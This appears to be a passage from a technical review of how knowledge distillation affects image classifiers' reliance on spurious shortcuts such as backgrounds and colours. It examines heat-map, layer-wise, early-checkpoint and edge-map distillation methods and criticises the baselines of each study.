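The ensemble study attributes the harm from ordinary teachers to the student's smaller capacity. The results fit that explanation, since distillation lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by 7.7 points for the ResNet-18 and only 1.9 for the ResNet-50. A small network may reproduce the teacher's use of the background, which is easy to detect, but not its finer features of birds. However, the ResNet-50 student also had the same architecture as its teachers, which may make matching easier regardless of size. Distilling a ResNet-50 into small and large versions of some other architecture would separate the effect of size from that of a shared architecture.

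A student's size also doesn't predict how much it gains when only the style of the images changes. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters gained 5.1 points, while a ResNet-34 with 21 million gained 0.8. Two narrow residual networks with 0.7 and 2.3 million parameters did slightly worse, but a MobileNet with 3.0 million gained 2.2 points.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, a September 2026 preprint, comes closest to a controlled test of an ordinary teacher with a known shortcut, though its planted-feature experiment used network traffic, not images. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the two students about 101,000 each. When the feature agreed with the class 90% of the time, both students relied on it nearly twice as much as the teacher, the distilled student slightly more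 than the hard-label one. The pattern was much the same at 50% agreement, where flipping the feature lowered macro-F1 by 0.068 and 0.069 for the students and 0.037 for the teacher. The distilled student relied on the feature clearly less only at 100% agreement, losing 0.870 against 0.945. The author had predicted that distillation would increase reliance, but concludes that reliance depends on model size, not training method. That is reasonable for partly reliable features, but the experiment had only one size of student, so it can't show how reliance changes as students shrink. The teacher did, however, affect its students' confidence. Students that never saw the planted feature were slightly more overconfident when their teachers relied on it than when their teachers were trained without a useful version of it, although their macro-F1 was unchanged.

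## Distillation methods changed to block shortcuts

Plain distillation only trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, which the student can do using a different cue. Several methods add another target, such as the teacher's heat maps or internal features, which should be harder to match with the wrong cue. Studies that also trained a student with plain distillation show how much the soft labels achieve without the extra target.

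### Matching the teacher's heat maps

Explanation distillation, introduced in 2024, trains a student to reproduce its teacher's heat maps. The loss measures the difference between the two networks' maps for the same image. Most of the students were trained on this loss alone, but their outputs also came to match the teacher's.

In the example with two cues, comparing heat maps reveals a student's reliance on the background that comparing scores misses. Shape and background are equally strong in the images (1, 1) and (2, 2), so a student with weights of (1, 1) gives the same scores as a teacher with weights of (2, 0), which uses only shape. The soft-label loss is therefore zero. A linear classifier's heat map lists each cue's contribution to the score, which is the cue's weight times its value. For the image (1, 1), the teacher's map is (2, 0) and the student's is (1, 1), so the squared difference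 between the maps is (2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Only student weights of (2, 0) reduce this difference to zero. Matching the maps also matches the scores, because the contributions add up to the score.

For photographs, the best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for a class and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The developers tested the method on three datasets in which every training image contained the shortcut:

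- In the digit images, each digit always had its own colour. The teacher, a ResNet-34, had trained on randomly coloured digits.
- In the dog photographs, Tibetan mastiffs wore red neckties and Pekingese wore purple bow ties. The teacher was CLIP, a large network trained on images with captions, which could tell the breeds apart without further training.
- In the object images, each class of object appeared on its own kind of scene. The teacher saw the same objects with random noise in place of the scene.

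The table gives accuracy with the training correlation intact, with unfamiliar colours or scenes (or no ties), and with the cues swapped between classes.

| Images | Network | As in training | New or missing cue | Swapped cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hard-label student | 100% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| | Plain distillation | 100% | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| | Heat-map student | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| | Teacher | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
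| Dogs | Hard-label student | 92.1% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| | Plain distillation | 86.1% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| | Heat-map student | 79.2% | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| | Teacher | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Objects | Hard-label student | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| | Plain distillation | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| | Heat-map student | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| | Teacher | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Changing the colour of the digits had almost no effect on the heat-map student. But plain distillation also reached 87.3% accuracy on swapped colours, even though each digit always had the same colour in training. This is probably because soft labels vary with the handwriting. A 4 that looks a little like a 9 gets a different soft label from a clear 4, and since both are the same colour, a student can't match both labels using colour alone.

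The plain student's success depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, its accuracy was 12.7 points lower on swapped colours than on familiar ones. At 0.001, the gap grew to 37.5 points, while the heat-map student's stayed at about one point. The slower student may not have trained for long enough to stop using colour, as in the linear example, where the student learns roughly the right scores long before it stops using the background. Validation images with the usual colours would not reveal the problem.

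The object images test reliance on backgrounds more directly. Swapping the scenes lowered accuracy by 63.6 points for the hard-label student, 32.3 for the plainly distilled one and 4.4 for the heat-map student. Plain distillation roughly halved the drop, but its student clearly still used the scene, since on familiar scenes it was 13.3 points more accurate than its teacher, which was never given the scene.

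The choice of map matters a great deal. Students that matched Grad-CAM maps scored only 23.8% on objects with swapped scenes, less than half the score of plain distillation. Matching the teacher's final features, without any heat map, gave 65.2%, so much of the benefit may come from matching something inside the network. The dog results are weak evidence. Their scores are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests a test set of 101 photographs. If so, the heat-map student classified two more dogs with swapped ties correctly than the plainly distilled student did.

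Replacing the background scenes with noise also requires cutting out every object. The same cutouts could instead be pasted onto random scenes to train the student on hard labels. That student would be a stronger baseline than one that saw only one kind of scene per class.

The latest version of the work extends the tests to five datasets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumonia, and compares the method with 14 others. The developers report that the method resists bias much better than all 14 and is more accurate on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

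### Matching a specialist teacher layer by layer

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, published in November 2025, objects that a teacher trained on a large general collection may have learned too little about the student's task. This is a reasonable concern for medical images, though it wasn't a problem with the dogs, where CLIP scored 96%. The researchers instead fine-tune a specialist teacher on a small subset of medical images, selected by hand to exclude the shortcut. The student trains on the full, biased collection.

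One of the study's examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many X-rays in popular datasets show patients after treatment, when a chest drain is in place. A network can learn to detect the drain, and it will then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The researchers attach a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers in both the teacher and the student. Each probe averages its layer's responses over the image and predicts the diagnosis from those averages. The student's loss is the hard-label cross-entropy plus the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each of these layers and at the output.

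The study uses probes because shortcuts tend to make a network confident too easily. It measures a layer's confidence as the sum over images of |f(x) − 0.5|, where f(x) is the probe's probability of disease. A probability of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the sum, and one of 0.55 adds 0.05. Suppose a student detects a drain and reaches 0.95 in a middle layer where the specialist teacher gives 0.55. The loss penalises this difference even if both networks reach 0.95 at the output, whereas plain distillation would not.

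The study finds that diffuse shortcuts, which spread through the whole image, and local ones, which occupy a small area, show up differently across the layers. The architecture of convolutional networks suggests why. Filters in the first layers cover only a few pixels, which is enough to detect a faint pattern that repeats everywhere, and averaging over the image preserves that pattern. A tube or a written mark covers a small area, so averaging dilutes it, and recognising its shape may require deeper layers that combine a wider area. This is an inference, but it would explain why correcting only the output could miss part of the problem.

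The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays (CheXpert), photographs of skin lesions (ISIC 2017) and synthetic brain scans. They report consistent improvements over hard-label training, and the student often did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. Matching the intermediate layers also reduced bias significantly more than distilling only the final layer, the most relevant comparison for soft labels. A small AlexNet worked as the teacher for a larger ResNet-18, so the teacher does not need more capacity than the student.

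The hand-selected images give this method an advantage over an ordinary hard-label student, which is trained without information about which images are free of the shortcut. A fair baseline would be trained on the biased collection first and then fine-tuned directly on the selected images. If that worked equally well, the improvement would be due to the selection, and distillation would add little.

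### Pushing the student away from an early teacher

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, an August 2026 preprint, proposes a method (ASD) that saves a copy of an ordinary teacher after 15% of its training. ASD assumes that features that are strong in this early copy but weaker in the finished teacher are shortcuts, and it trains the student to avoid them. It needs neither a debiased teacher nor selected images.

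If h_early(x) and h_final(x) are the two copies' features for image x in the layer before the output, the change is

Δh(x) = h_early(x) − h_final(x)

The student's loss is

L = L_hard + L_soft + r · (0.8 · L_contrast + L_suppress)

L_hard and L_soft are the usual losses on hard and soft labels, and r rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 epochs. L_contrast is low when the student's features for an image are closer to the finished teacher's features for that image than to the early copy's features for it or the finished teacher's features for other images. L_suppress penalises the student if more than a tenth of its feature vector's length lies along the four directions in which the teacher's features changed most across a batch.

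On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, ASD scored 49.1% on stylised images, compared with 48.1% for plain distillation. The paper calls this gap modest. Both students were about 80% accurate on the original images. The main text gives no stylised score for the hard-label student, so the overall benefit of distillation on this test is unknown. On corrupted images, ASD's mean corruption error was within one unit of plain distillation's for all six pairs of networks, and for one pair it was worse.

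#### Whether the teacher drops shortcuts as it trains

The assumption has some support. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did much better on its worst group after longer training, so a network can rely less on a misleading background as it trains. But the finished network still misclassified 40% of its worst group. The background remained useful on 95% of the training images. ASD would pull a student towards this network's final features, including any that detect water.

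The calculation also has a weakness, because it measures how much a response changes but ignores whether it rises or falls. Suppose the teacher's response to a texture falls from 3 to 2 while its response to the shape of a wing rises from 1 to 4. Then Δh is (1, −3), and most of the change comes from the wing. A student that copied the finished teacher exactly would have features of (2, 4), and 71% of that vector's length lies along Δh. L_suppress would therefore penalise the student mainly for responding to the wing's shape.

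The paper proves that the method finds the shortcut directions, but only by assuming that shortcut features lie at right angles to useful features and that shortcut features change more. Whether shortcut features do change more is the question at issue. In the researchers' ResNet-34, the selected directions accounted for less of the features at the end of training (0.13) than in the early copy (0.25), so the wing example is less of a concern for that teacher. This result doesn't show what the fading features responded to. They may have responded to texture or background, or they may have been a crude detector of the object that the teacher later replaced with a better one.

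Another measurement, the average cosine between the student's features and Δh, is weaker evidence for ASD than it appears. It was −0.36 for ASD and 0.00 for plain distillation, where a negative value means the two point in opposite directions. But Δh contains the finished teacher's features with a minus sign, so the features of a student trained to copy the teacher's will tend to point away from Δh. Plain distillation does not align the student's internal features with the teacher's, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero, so the 0.00 does not indicate that the plain student uses shortcuts.

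The researchers also discuss CkptKD, an existing method that trains students to imitate earlier copies of the teacher. Its students had a higher mCE than plain distillation for five of the six pairs, which they attribute to texture and background bias in the early copy. But CkptKD's ResNet-18 was also much less accurate on the original images, at 73.9% against 80.2%, and a poor teacher would explain both the lower accuracy and the higher mCE.

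A better test would use images with a known shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, one could swap the background behind each bird and measure how far the teacher's features move along the four selected directions, then repeat the measurement after swapping the bird instead. If the directions represent the background, swapping the background should move the features much further along them than swapping the bird.

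#### How much the early copy contributes

The paper includes a comparison that should isolate the early copy's contribution by using only other images as negative examples. However, the five accuracies and standard deviations listed for this version are identical to those for plain distillation, and the table describes its loss as hard labels plus ordinary distillation. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding the whole method to plain distillation. CRD, an older contrastive method that does not use an early copy, did slightly better than ASD on the ResNet-18 student, with 80.7% accuracy against 80.5% and an mCE of 85.2 against 85.6.

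ASD did not improve on plain distillation for ResNet-8×4, which the paper describes as its most heavily compressed student. The network scored 73.1% with ASD, 73.3% with plain distillation and 71.9% with hard labels. According to the paper, such a small network still needs low-level cues. That is possible, but the difference is only 0.2 points. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because WRN-40-1, which has fewer parameters in its usual CIFAR version, gained 0.8 points from ASD. ShuffleNet-V1, another small network, gained 0.9 with the same teacher as ResNet-8×4.

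### Training beside a partner that sees only edges

ASD has to infer which features are undesirable. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, remove some of them from the input instead. They train two ResNet-18s side by side, one on photographs and the other on edge maps of the same photographs. A Sobel filter, which responds to changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, produces the edge maps. The loss for the photograph network is

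L = H(y, p) + λ · KL(p ‖ p_edge) + γ · ‖z − z_edge‖²

Here p and z are the photograph network's probabilities and features, p_edge and z_edge are its partner's, and λ and γ set the weight of each term. The partner's loss has the same form with the roles reversed. This is a looser kind of distillation than the others, because both networks are still learning and influence each other. Only the photograph network is used after training.

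Gowda and colleagues tested the method on object photographs with a different tint for each class, on digits with coloured strokes or backgrounds, and on classifying faces by gender. In the training faces, all the women were blond and none of the men were. Over three runs, the method was more accurate than a ResNet-18 trained on hard labels when the tints were absent, when the digits' colours were random, and when the faces were of blond men and non-blond women. It was also more accurate on stylised versions of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small pictures.

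These results suggest that the photograph network relied less on colour and texture, but they are weaker evidence that it relied less on scenery. A uniform tint leaves little trace in an edge map, so the partner network can't learn it, but a shoreline or a row of reeds has clear edges, and the partner could train the photograph network to rely on those. The comparison with a hard-label network also doesn't separate the effect of the edge maps from the effect of having a partner. A control pair of networks that both received ordinary photographs would do so.

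Kihara and colleagues came closer than InBiaseD to isolating the effect of soft labels, and their edge-map teacher raised its student's shape bias only modestly. InBiaseD may do better because it also aligns features, but the two results can't be compared directly, since InBiaseD's is accuracy on stylised images and theirs is shape bias.

CaDistill, from the 2025 work on canonical latent representations, provides a more direct test of reliance on backgrounds. The student learns from a diffusion model's internal features for representative examples of each class, with most of the irrelevant detail removed. CaDistill did better on the Backgrounds Challenge than CFGDistill, a related method without this step, because it classified images with misleading backgrounds more accurately, not because it did worse on images with helpful ones. But both methods transfer features, so the comparison doesn't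 show how a student trained on soft labels alone would do.

### Soft labels alone and independent tests

The heat map experiments give the best estimate of the effect of soft labels alone, since they compare students trained with hard labels, plain distillation and heat maps. On images with swapped cues, plain distillation achieved 89% of the improvement that heat maps made over hard labels for the digits, 86% for the dogs and 72% for the objects. An extra target seems most valuable for scenery, where plain distillation left a large loss.

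However, none of the three teachers relied on the shortcut. If a teacher uses the background, its heat maps and intermediate layers will reflect that, and a student that matches them more closely may use the background more. ASD is the only method here designed to improve on what an ordinary classifier passes on, and it has not been tested on images with swapped backgrounds.

Each method's developers also chose its settings and ran the comparisons. Even careful researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning plain distillation, and tuning can have a large effect. In the digit experiment, reducing the learning rate alone nearly tripled the plain student's loss of accuracy on swapped colours.

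No one appears to have published an independent replication of explanation distillation, specialist-teacher distillation, ASD, InBiaseD or CaDistill. A separate group added Grad-CAM and other explanation maps to the soft-label loss and reports that students match their teachers more closely, including on a version of Waterbirds. This supports the general idea of distilling explanations, but the loss is different, and the students in the earlier failure with Grad-CAM matched the maps without soft labels.

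*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* also concludes that students resist shortcuts better when they match how the teacher reaches its answers. But when every image contained a planted digit, matching the teacher's attention maps helped only one of the paper's three students. By contrast, a similar method beat plain distillation by 5.0 points on the objects with swapped scenes.
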